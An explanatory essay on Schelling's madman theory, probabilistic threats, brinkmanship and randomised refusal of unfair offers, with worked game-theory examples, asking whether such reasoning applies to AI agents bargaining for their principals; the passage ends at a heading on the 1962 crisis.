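# Madman theory and threats that leave something to chance as arguments for unpredictable AI agents

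## Threats, credibility and three meanings of unpredictability

Madman theory and the threat that leaves something to chance are ideas from Cold War strategy about how to make a threat believable when carrying it out would ruin both sides. Madman theory holds that a leader's threats work better if others think the leader is irrational or extreme. With a threat that leaves something to chance, the threatener does not fully control whether the threat is carried out, so defying it may or may not lead to disaster. Both ideas go against the usual advice to stay calm, clear and self-controlled when facing an opponent.

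Game theory is the study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. The American economist Thomas Schelling began applying it to global security and the arms race in the mid-1950s, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005). He set out the argument about threats that leave something to chance in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, also used game theory, and lectured in Boston in March 1959 on "The Political Uses of Madness".

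### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other down a single lane. Each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither does. The payoffs below come from Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, which use them for two countries that can each escalate a crisis or hold back, but they fit the drivers equally well. Driver A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

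| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Suppose A tells B, "I will drive on whatever you do." If B believes it, B swerves, since losing 1 is better than losing 5, and A wins. But if B drives on anyway, A loses 5 by carrying out the threat and only 1 by swerving. A would rather swerve, and B can work this out, so B has no reason to swerve. Making the crash worse does not solve this problem, because it gives A a stronger reason to back down as well as giving B more to fear.

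A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry it out if the target defies it. In this game, one can calculate how much credibility A needs. If B puts the chance that A will drive on at *c*, then swerving is worth −*c* to B on average, and driving on is worth (1 − *c*) − 5*c*, or 1 − 6*c*. Swerving is the better choice once *c* is above one fifth, so B can have good reason to swerve even while thinking A is quite unlikely to drive on. If a crash were worth −100 to B instead of −5, *c* would only have to be above one in a hundred. But if A is free to choose at the last moment, A has no reason to drive on even one time in a hundred against an opponent who will not swerve.

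Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only their own. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver picks at random and goes straight one time in five. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes the same game with two countries mobilising over territory. It treats the lopsided outcomes as plausible when something marks out one side as the likely winner, such as having visibly more to gain, and the random one as more plausible when there is no such cue. With the payoffs above, Slantchev calculates that random play produces disaster 4 per cent of the time, a win for one side 32 per cent of the time, and mutual restraint 64 per cent of the time. Each player averages −0.2, which is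 worse than the 0 they would both get by always swerving.

### Tying one's own hands

A driver can escape this by giving up the choice. If A visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window before B has committed to anything, B's best reply is to swerve, because A no longer can. In Slantchev's version, one player burns the bridge behind its own army before the crisis begins. This raises that player's expected payoff from −0.2 to 1, solely because it has fewer options.

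The steering wheel and the bridge are commitment devices, which remove or penalise one's own later choice to back down. Schelling gives an example of the penalising kind in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also saw that the seller might get around this by finding the third party and offering a small sum to call off the bet.

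That weak point applies to any commitment, which works only if the other side can see it and nobody can easily undo it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically, but it has not yet told the Americans, so the machine deters nobody. Timing matters too. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling borrows the doctrine of the "last clear chance" from accident law, which blames whichever party could still have avoided the collision when the other no longer could. He argues that in a contest of threats, the advantage often goes to the party that leaves this last chance to the opponent. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can prevent the crash.

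### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Deterrence means using threats to prevent an act, and compellence means using them to bring one about. The word "compellence" seems to have originated in *Arms and Influence* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017). Schelling wanted it because "coercion" covers both cases and English had no obvious counterpart to "deterrence".

In practice, deterrence and compellence differ in who has to move first. Someone who parks a car across a road deters other drivers, and if they stop, nothing happens. Clearing a parked car out of the road by threatening to hit it is harder, because the driver must be going too fast to stop in time but still leave the owner just long enough to start the engine and get away. Compellence usually means starting the harmful action, or committing to it irrevocably, and stopping once the target gives in. It needs a deadline, because without one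 the target can keep putting off compliance. The demand is also less clear than in deterrence, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", doesn't specify how far.

Deterrence has its own weakness, which Slantchev illustrates with Berlin. The Soviet Union could send advisers, then tanks for training, then a division to calm a border incident it had provoked, and at each point ask whether this counted as an invasion. Strategists call such small steps salami tactics. No single step is worth a nuclear war, so a threat of certain nuclear war loses credibility with each one. Much of the appeal of threatening a risk of war is that a small risk is a more believable response to a small step.

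Advocates of frightening behaviour easily forget that every threat implies a promise, called assurance, that the punishment will not follow if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" can stop someone only if it also means that standing still is safe. Schelling sometimes relied on the vague threat that he would get angry if his children misbehaved, but the threat lost its effect when one child pointed out to another that "Daddy's mad already". The same failure would be far worse between nuclear powers, because an enemy who believes that an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike first, which is what the threat was supposed to prevent. A threat can therefore fail if the target thinks the punishment is either too unlikely or likely whatever they do.

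### Hidden moves, known odds and doubtful minds

People who recommend unpredictability in a conflict may mean any of three things, and reasons that support one often don't support the others.

The oldest sense of unpredictability in game theory is the mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among moves at random, with set probabilities, so that an opponent cannot anticipate the choice. It applies mainly to games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a simple example, two children each show one side of a coin. The first wins a penny if the sides match, and the second wins a penny if they differ. A child who favours heads will lose steadily to anyone who notices. A child who flips the coin will break even on average, however clever the opponent is. This works even if the opponent knows the odds, as long as they cannot tell how the coin will land each time.

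In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that this reasoning does not carry over to situations that mix conflict with common interest, as nearly all threats do. In those situations, a player often wants the opponent to predict the move correctly. In the coin game, a player loses a penny if the opponent learns their choice. In chicken, neither player gains by keeping a commitment secret. A player who has irrevocably committed to driving on gains 1 if the opponent learns of it, compared with an average of −0.2 for secret random play. The players fall back on the random equilibrium when neither can commit.

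A government can make some moves openly and hide others in the same war. In Schelling's example, a government makes clear which limits it will observe in a limited war, but sends out its aircraft at random times within those limits so that the enemy cannot prepare. Openness and secrecy can also conflict. Stationing troops in a disputed area is good evidence that a government would fight for it, but it also reveals exactly where the troops are.

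In a second meaning of unpredictability, the threatener announces the odds of a threat but leaves the outcome to chance. An example is "If you cross this line I will roll a die, and on a six we both go over the cliff." The target knows the rule and the odds, and is uncertain only about the roll. Schelling used the term "fractional threat" for a threat to be carried out with a stated probability below one. Brinkmanship is closely related, and means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, so that the other side yields first. Arms Control Wonk traces the word to a 1956 campaign speech by Adlai Stevenson. In both cases, the threatener must be unable to overrule the result, because a threatener who could decide after seeing the die would ignore every six, and the target would know it.

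The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences draws from Schelling's analysis the lesson that countries should keep an adversary guessing about how they will respond to aggression. This wording is loose, because the adversary in the underlying model knows the odds of a response, though not whether one will come. One country commits in advance to mobilise with a certain probability if the other does, and the other observes this commitment before choosing whether to mobilise. An adversary who had no idea of the odds might put them at zero.

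The third meaning is a reputation for irrationality, which leaves others in doubt about what the person making the threat wants and whether that person can weigh the consequences or exercise self-control. The person need not act randomly or even erratically. Schelling's example is a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies explosives to anarchists and walks unharmed past the London police. He carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the ball that would set it off. He explains that he is safe because the police believe he would use the device, though everyone would expect a normal man not to. He is "unpredictable" only by the standard of what a sensible person would do in his place, since as far as the police can tell, he is certain to blow up everyone nearby if they seize him.

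Each of these kinds of unpredictability can fail differently. A mixed strategy fails when the opponent finds a pattern in it. A threat with known odds fails when the target does not believe that the threatener will really let chance decide, and it also carries the risk that chance will produce the outcome that hurts everyone. A reputation for irrationality fails if the target sees through the act. It can also fail when the target believes it, because someone mad enough to carry out the punishment may seem mad enough to inflict it on a target who has complied. The target then has no assurance of being spared, and so no reason to give in. Evidence therefore has to be sorted by the kind of unpredictability it concerns before it can be used. For example, the fact that goalkeepers benefit from diving at random is not evidence that presidents benefit from seeming unhinged.

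### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Two features of such agents make these old arguments relevant again. First, developers may want agents to be reliably restrained, and others can exploit a reliably restrained agent. In the table above, a driver who is known to swerve gets −1 against anyone willing to exploit it. Second, a principal can choose in advance how its agent will respond to defiance, which looks like a ready-made commitment device. Such delegation predates AI agents. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions company owners who gain by sending a manager with limited powers to negotiate, and Slantchev lists letting computers play out a war scenario among the ways a government might give up its own choice. He adds that delegation can backfire and that the opponent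 may not believe in it. Both warnings seem to apply with some force to software, because a rival usually cannot inspect its settings and its owner can often change them during a dispute. If the device does work, both sides can use it, and two principals who each send an agent that never swerves will get −5 apiece.

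## Threats carried out only with some probability

A threat to do something that would hurt both sides harms the threatener only if it fails, because the punishment happens only then. In chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling used this fact to explain why anyone would threaten only a chance of punishment. If threats never failed, there would be little reason to threaten anything less than certain punishment, because a larger threat than necessary does the threatener no harm when the other side gives in. A promise, by contrast, has to be kept when it succeeds, so someone who promises more than necessary has to give more than necessary.

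Schelling listed several reasons threats fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants or fears. The target may not hear the threat in time, or may not believe it. The target may have made a commitment that the threatener doesn't know about, or may be unable to comply. If the threatener can't back out, it must then carry out a punishment that hurts both sides and achieves nothing.

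### How large the chance has to be

In Schelling's model, the threatener first commits to punishing defiance with probability *q* and otherwise doing nothing. The target, knowing *q*, then obeys or defies. The target gets 0 if it obeys, gains 1 if it defies and goes unpunished, and loses *X* if it defies and is punished. The threatener gains 1 if the target obeys, gets 0 if it leaves defiance unpunished, and loses *Y* if it punishes.

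On average, defying is worth (1 − *q*) − *qX* to the target. This is less than the 0 it would get by obeying only if

*q* > 1/(1 + *X*).

Now let *P* be the probability that the threat fails for one of the outside reasons above, however large *q* is. The threatener gains 1 with probability 1 − *P*. With probability *P* the target defies anyway, and the threatener loses *qY* on average. The threat is therefore worth (1 − *P*) − *PqY*, which is better than making no threat only if

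*q* < (1 − *P*)/(*PY*).

Suppose that *X* and *Y* are both 9 and that *P* is 0.2. The chance of punishment then has to be above 0.10 to work and below about 0.44 to be worth threatening. A threat of certain punishment is worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1.0, so the threatener would do better to make no threat. A threat with a chance of punishment just above 0.10 is worth about 0.62. It deters the same targets as the certain threat, but leads to punishment in about 2 per cent of cases rather than 20.

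With these stakes, a threat that is certain to be carried out if defied is worth making only if it fails less than one time in ten. A fractional threat can be worth making even when failure is much more common, but no threat is worth making once *P* passes about 0.53.

The formulas also show why the idea appealed to people who could punish only with a catastrophe. If *X* and *Y* are 999 instead of 9, a chance just above one in a thousand is enough, and the threat is still worth about 0.60 on average. This holds only if the threatener can set the odds that finely and the target believes them. Even then, that average includes a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing 999.

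Schelling pointed out that carrying out a threat only with some probability is just a way to scale down a punishment that is otherwise too big. If the threatener could fine both sides any amount up to the maximum, a guaranteed fine of a tenth of the maximum would work as well as a one-in-ten chance of the full fine. His example is a person who has only a grenade and would prefer tear gas. An AI agent that can delay a delivery or withhold a small payment already has a small punishment available, so it doesn't need to leave a larger one to chance.

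The lottery by itself also doesn't make the threat believable. It reduces the threatener's average loss from answering defiance to about 0.9, down from 9, but a threatener who can overrule the draw still loses the full 9 if the draw selects punishment and it carries that out.

### Accidents

Schelling also considered inadvertent fulfilment, in which the target is punished by accident despite having complied or being about to comply. A gun pointed at a burglar may go off before he can surrender, and a dog that bites trespassers may bite other visitors. Sometimes the threatener cannot make the threat without running this risk. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Words alone would not convince the hitchhiker, so the driver has to start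 taking the risk before the hitchhiker can respond.

If the chance of an accident is proportional to the threat, it can be written as *aq*. Leaving aside the other reasons for failure, the threat is worth (1 − *aq*) − *aqY*, which is above 0 only if

*q* < 1/(*a*(1 + *Y*)).

When *Y* is 9 and *a* is 0.5, this ceiling is 0.20 and the best threat is worth about 0.5. When *a* is 1, the ceiling falls to 0.10. A threat works only if the chance of punishment is above 0.10, so no worthwhile threat remains.

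Schelling left the lower limit at 1/(1 + *X*), which is right if the accident happens before the target has chosen, as in the car, because neither choice avoids it. But if accidents can also strike after the target has complied, complying carries an average loss of *aqX*, and the lower limit rises to 1/(1 + (1 − *a*)*X*). With *a* at 0.5, the chance of punishment must now be between 0.18 and 0.20, and the best threat is worth about 0.09 instead of 0.5. Every threat depends on assuring the target that complying will reduce its risk, so no threat can work at *a* = 1, where the target is as likely to suffer after complying as after defying.

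### When targets differ in resolve

The advice to threaten as little as possible depends on an assumption that Schelling called "somewhat special". He assumed that *P* stays the same whatever the size of the threat, as if there were only two kinds of target. In his example, some burglars steal for money and would all be deterred by a high enough chance of prison, while others steal for fun and can't be deterred. If burglars instead vary smoothly in how much risk they will accept, each increase in the chance of prison deters a few more.

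In the worked example, suppose that a fifth of targets still cannot be deterred, but the others now differ in the smallest chance of punishment that would stop them. These chances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, so the average is still 0.10. The table compares a threat's value to the threatener in the two cases.

| Chance of punishment | Deterrable targets all alike | Deterrable targets vary |
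|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Just above 0.10 | 0.62 | −0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When targets vary in resolve, the threat that was best when they were alike produces a net loss, because more than half of them defy it and the threatener has to keep punishing them. The best threat is now twice as likely to be carried out. A probabilistic threat is still better than a certain one, but a threatener who doesn't know how resolve varies cannot tell which probability to choose, and one that is too low can be worse than making no threat. If the probabilities needed to deter different targets were spread evenly between 0 and 1, no threat would be worth making.

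If the threat fails because communication breaks down, Schelling's original assumption is more reasonable, since a message can get lost no matter how severe the threat is.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

The same arithmetic applies to bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about the money should accept even $1, so a proposer has little reason to fear refusal. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) explains that the threat to reject an unfair offer can support an equilibrium, but not a "subgame perfect" one. The equilibrium relies on a refusal that would never be in the responder's interest once she had received the offer.

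Suppose the responder can commit to a policy in advance and thinks $5 each is fair. If a proposer demands $8, she can accept with a probability just under 5/8. His average return is then just under $5, so he would have done slightly better to ask for $5. She gets about $1.25 on average, whereas she would get nothing from his demand if her policy were to refuse everything above $5.

This is a fractional threat to refuse with a probability just over 3/8. By demanding $8 instead of $5, the proposer gains $3 if she accepts and loses $5 if she refuses, so *X* is 5/3 and Schelling's formula also gives a lower limit of 3/8. For any demand above $5, she accepts with a probability just under 5 divided by the demand. The table compares this rule with the acceptance rates of human players that *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) quotes from an experimental paper.

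| Proposer demands | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average under the rule | Human acceptance | Proposer's average against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | just under 71% | just under $5 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | just under 63% | just under $5 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | 20% | $1.80 |

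People refuse large demands much more often than the rule prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense when some responders accept such demands more readily than others. Suppose most responders accept a demand for $7 with 70 per cent probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it with 90 per cent probability, demanding $7 pays better than asking for $5. A refusal rate that only just makes the larger demand unprofitable is therefore too low in a mixed population, for much the same reason that the smallest threat failed when targets differed in resolve.

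Language models also seem to take the risk of refusal into account. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models' choices in the ultimatum game depended on the stakes and on whether the opponent was a human or an AI. They also found that offers which looked altruistic reflected the risk of refusal. This suggests that a published refusal policy could influence such a model, though the paper didn't test such a policy.

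### Where the rule came from

The rule grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) recalled his earlier proof that, given a few other assumptions, liars can in some situations exploit any bargaining system whose outcomes are always Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

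Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, responded to Armstrong's proof by giving up Pareto optimality. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he imagined two programs that can read each other's code playing four rounds of a game. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. One program offers a deal that would give it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky would refuse, because accepting would invite everyone to offer the same deal. But if the other program honestly believed that the fair split was 13 to 11 in its own favour, he would settle for 11 to 10. Both would get more than 8 but less than 12, so the other program would gain nothing by skewing its idea of fairness.

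Yudkowsky asked whether this principle was already in the literature, and mentioned that someone had suggested Schelling without giving a chapter. Chapter 7 would have been a good guess because its lower limit gives exactly the later, randomised version of the rule, although the chapter is about threats, not fair division. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised the 2013 idea for games in which each player has a set of outcomes that don't feel exploitative.

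Yudkowsky added a lottery to the 2013 rule in *Ultimatum Game*, where he also wrote that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch. He later included the rule in a children's classroom scene in a serial novel. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extended the rule from unfair offers to threats in general.

Samin's version of chicken shows a drawback of the extension. Each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 5 and the second loses 1. Samin treats 2 each as fair, because the drivers could average that by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, he recommends swerving 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than the fair 2, but the driver who follows the policy averages about −4, compared with −1 for always swerving. If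 every driver would exploit someone who always swerves, the policy does better than always swerving only if about half of them accept the coin toss because of it. Each encounter with a driver who doesn't accept carries a 3 per cent chance of a crash, and that risk adds up for an agent with many encounters.

### Objections to the rule

The rule depends on what each player considers fair, and honest people disagree about that. Suppose each player thinks they deserve $6 of the $10. The proposer demands $6, and the responder, who thinks the proposer deserves only $4, accepts just under two thirds of the time. Just over a third of their deals fail, although neither is trying to exploit the other. A commenter on Samin's post worried that in complicated real negotiations, with many things to disagree about, the losses could be almost as bad as those from never giving in.

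Second offers are a bigger problem, because a proposer can demand $9, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if she refuses. He then averages about $7. Samin recommends rejecting every first offer from someone who might improve it, explaining the policy, and only then letting chance decide. However, people also improve their offers for honest reasons, such as finding that their alternative is worse than they expected, and a responder who refuses to reopen talks gives up good deals.

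More basically, the proposer may not respond to the policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that a fair policy prevents conflict only if others adopt it too or choose their best reply to it. The responder deliberately doesn't adjust her policy to the proposer's, because doing so would make her exploitable. The proposer can reason in the same way and commit to a large demand before he learns her policy. DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but doesn't think the argument for fair policies shows that they will.

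Samin replies that a demander who ignores the policy should get the same treatment as any other, since the randomised refusals make ignoring it unprofitable. A demander who has locked in a demand for $8 still averages less than $5. But he learns this only by losing money, and someone who commits before learning the policy may be betting on meeting softer responders. It also isn't always clear who counts as a demander. A commenter pointed out that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder, which gives an agent a reason to look like one. Samin would swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone has sent to influence him, so he would need to be able to tell them apart.

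A commitment race occurs when each side hurries to bind itself before the other can. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a way out. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from ending in disaster. Given the objections, I think the rule works against a counterpart who learns it before making a demand and cares about the average result, which is a narrower setting than its supporters hope for.

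### A lottery that both sides can check

Threats carried out only with some probability and randomised refusals both need a lottery that the threatener must abide by and the target can check. The threatener's policy is public, and only the lottery's outcome is random.

A party can gain from being able to commit to the odds. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who suggests policies and a responder who approves or rejects them, sometimes without the information to judge them. Under some conditions, the responder gains by committing in advance to reject more of the proposals she cannot judge, because the proposer then moderates more often. In some examples, the proposer gains too.

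In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee at a financial technology company describes trying a public policy of this kind on his boss. He published the probability that he would stay after his annual review: 100 per cent for the top rating, 90 for an average one, 70 for a below-average one and 50 if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to use a random number generator with a hashed seed, but the company didn't think that was necessary. The story doesn't show that the policy changed his rating, and a roll that required him to quit would have tested his commitment much more severely.

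A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It is easy to compute, but in practice nobody can work backwards from it or find different data that match. Publishing the hash of a seed stops the employee from changing the seed later, but he could still try many seeds beforehand and pick one that gives the result he wants. A commit-and-reveal scheme closes this gap by giving both sides a part in the draw:

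1. The responder picks a long secret number at random and publishes its hash.
2. The proposer makes his demand and names a number of his own.
3. The responder reveals her number, and the proposer checks it against the hash.
4. Both add the two numbers and divide by 1,000. If the demand was for $8, a remainder below 376 means refusal.

Neither side can steer the result, because each fixes a number without knowing the other's. But the responder learns the result first and could refuse to reveal it, so the rules have to count silence as a refusal. The two sides can instead agree to use the next number from a public source of randomness that neither controls. They can also use a verifiable random function, which lets the holder of a secret key compute a random-looking number from an agreed input, together with a proof that anyone can check.

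Software can make a random draw that the target can check. Making the threatener obey the result is harder, and how much harder depends on the punishment. If the punishment is refusing an offer, a program with sole authority to accept can carry it out by letting the offer lapse. An attack requires action that the threatener would prefer not to take, so some mechanism outside the threatener's control has to carry it out.

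The owners may revive even a lapsed offer. Once the draw results in refusal, both would gain by overruling their software and making a deal, just as Schelling's house seller could gain by paying the third party to call off the buyer's bet. To prevent this, the software must also block later deals, including the honest second offers described above.

Yudkowsky argues that some agents would need no outside device. An agent following what he calls logical decision theory takes into account that others may have predicted how it decides. It refuses a bad offer because being willing to accept would have led others to make more of them. His analysis assumes that each side knows the other's algorithm, so the target still needs a way to check which algorithm it faces.

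A track record can partly replace inspection. If an agent announces a one-in-ten chance of punishment for each act of defiance and then lets 30 acts pass, either the announced odds are false or something has happened that had about a 4 per cent chance. This helps with small, frequent disputes. There is no such record for a threat that someone may have to carry out only once, and for those threats Schelling relied instead on dangers that neither side could switch off.

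## Raising a shared risk of disaster

A government that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely. Schelling based chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict* on this difference. With a fractional threat, the lottery that decides whether to carry it out takes place only after the other side defies it. To make a threat that leaves something to chance, the threatener enters or prolongs a situation that may get out of hand, and the danger lasts until someone gives way. Schelling worded the message as "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

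The threat depends on the final decision being partly out of the leader's control, because a leader who can still choose will usually prefer to do nothing. Schelling therefore thought it could make sense to keep an enemy uncertain about where events would lead, but not about the leader's motives.

Schelling's *Arms and Influence* describes two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump. If the ground is firm and both have perfect balance, one can stand at the edge without frightening the other. But on loose pebbles in a gusty wind, each step towards the edge makes it more likely that one will slip and drag the other down. A climber can credibly take such a step because it is dangerous but not suicidal.

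To raise the shared risk of war, a country has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops, introducing new weapons or putting nuclear forces on alert, as Nixon did in 1969. Announcing a higher risk isn't enough because, as Schelling pointed out, nobody can tell an enemy that they were 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and are 7 per cent ready today. Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. The owner can't stop it, and it runs until the enemy complies. The more automatic the box is, the less the enemy gains by holding out in the hope that the owner will lose their nerve.

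As with the speeding driver and the hitchhiker, both sides bear the risk from the start, even if the threat works. A 1 per cent risk of disaster each week adds up to about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. The threatener therefore has to choose a risk low enough to accept for as long as the target takes to comply.

Schelling identified several sources of chance in a crisis. Equipment can fail, or a radar can give a false alarm. One side can misread the other's intentions, or realize that its own have been misread. Subordinates and allies may act on delegated authority or without authorization. A crisis also becomes harder to stop as both governments commit to positions that neither will abandon. Even a calm government's decisions are unpredictable under pressure, because they may depend on who happens to be in the room.

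### How much risk a side will run

Suppose that a side will win if it holds out, unless disaster comes first. If the probability of disaster is *p*, holding out is worth (1 − *p*) × win + *p* × disaster on average. This is better than conceding only while *p* is below the side's critical risk:

critical risk = (win − concede)/(win − disaster).

Take two rivals who value victory and fear disaster equally, but differ in what conceding would cost them.

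| | Win | Concede | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 10 | 0 | −90 | 10/100 = 10% |
| Rival B | 10 | −5 | −90 | 15/100 = 15% |

If the risk of disaster rises gradually, both hold out until it reaches 10 per cent, and then A yields. B wins because it would lose more than A by backing down. In this literature, B is said to have greater resolve, meaning that it will run a higher risk of disaster to get its way.

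If both had known these numbers, A would have conceded at the start and nobody would have run any risk. Real crises last because each side is unsure of the other's limit. Both sides can also end up running more total risk than their limits, because critical risk applies only to the danger still ahead, not the danger already survived. Suppose each further day carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster and each rival keeps expecting the other to give way after one more. Over five days the chance of disaster is about 23 per cent, which neither would have accepted in advance.

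### Why the more resolved side can lose

The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of this idea. A challenger decides whether to accept the status quo or start a crisis. If it starts a crisis, the defender either gives in or escalates, then the challenger faces the same choice, and so on. Each escalation increases the risk of a disaster that neither side would choose. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988), each state is uncertain how resolved the other is.

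Uncertainty changes the calculation, because a state that holds out may find that its opponent does too. Let *x* be the probability that the opponent will yield after one more step, and suppose that the state itself will yield if the opponent doesn't. Taking that step is worthwhile only if

*x* > *p*/(1 − *p*) × (concede − disaster)/(win − concede).

For a step with a 5 per cent risk, rival A has to put the chance that B will yield above 47 per cent, while B needs only a 30 per cent chance that A will. B is still the more resolved. But if A believes there is a 60 per cent chance that B will yield, and B believes there is only a 20 per cent chance that A will, then A escalates and B backs down. This is one way to reach the result of Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction,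 in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.)

More strangely, a state in the 1988 model may become less likely to prevail as its resolve increases. The random equilibrium of chicken is a simple illustration. With the payoffs used earlier, each driver drives on one time in five and wins 16 per cent of the time. Suppose B now loses 2 by swerving instead of 1, and both drivers know it. A's odds must leave B indifferent between swerving and driving on, so A now drives on one time in four. B still drives on one time in five, because A's payoffs haven't changed. A therefore wins 20 per cent of the time and B only 15 per cent, although B now has more to lose by giving way. The result depends on both drivers playing this equilibrium, which real governments may not do. But it shows that an opponent won't necessarily become more cautious when a state is resolved and known to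 be.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, Powell also modelled a different strategy, in which leaders stay in control. A state deliberately does limited damage and threatens to do more, so the pressure comes from the threat of further damage rather than the risk of an accident. States in the model tend to prefer smaller strikes, and having small options may make a nuclear exchange more likely because they are easier to choose. The two strategies overlap in practice. Schelling thought that a single nuclear strike on enemy territory would both hurt the enemy directly and raise the chance of all-out war, because nobody knows how the exchange would continue.

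The early models gave military strength almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off between power and risk. A challenger that brings more force to bear does better in a limited fight but makes the fight more likely to escalate. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side.

### Whether nuclear threats coerce anyone

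If brinkmanship works, nuclear states should gain from it. Two studies published in the same journal issue in January 2013 seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state win by increasing its resolve, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a higher risk of one. In the example above, if a larger arsenal cut A's loss in a disaster from 90 to 50, A's critical risk would rise from 10 to about 17 per cent and A would outlast B. In Kroenig's data on 52 pairings of opponents in nuclear crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its goals.

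In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 threats of military force between 1918 and 2001 that demanded some change from the target. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are a poor means of seizing what is in dispute, and using them as a punishment would do the user too much harm. They accept that the weapons may still deter.

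Both findings could be true, because the studies asked different questions. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones and counted a state as successful if it achieved its goals, which may mean keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, and looked only at compellence. Kroenig's 52 pairings are weaker evidence than 52 independent cases would be, since several come from the same crisis.

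The mechanism is also disputed. In H-Diplo's roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser objected that Kroenig underestimates the extent to which even a smaller arsenal could cause the stronger society to collapse. If superiority reduces A's loss only from 90 to 85, A's critical risk rises only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Glaser added that in many crises between nuclear powers, nobody considers using the weapons.

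*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) criticises both sides for drawing unwarranted conclusions. The main problem is strategic selection, meaning that states choose which disputes to start and which threats to make. A government that expects to lose to a nuclear opponent may give in before the opponent threatens anything, so the recorded threats are disproportionately against governments that are harder to coerce. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result holds after they correct for selection, but Downes and Glaser think most studies have not dealt with the problem adequately.

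Neither dataset directly tests Schelling's mechanism. His argument concerns how much shared danger each side created and how much it would bear, and the size of an arsenal is at best a rough guide to either. A test would need a measure of the risk in each crisis. Bell and Macdonald (2019) note in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that researchers tend to assume nuclear crises follow one logic, though they disagree about what it is. An average over many crises could hide an effect that exists only where leaders have partly lost control, so a single well-documented crisis is worth examining closely.

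### Thirteen days in October 1962

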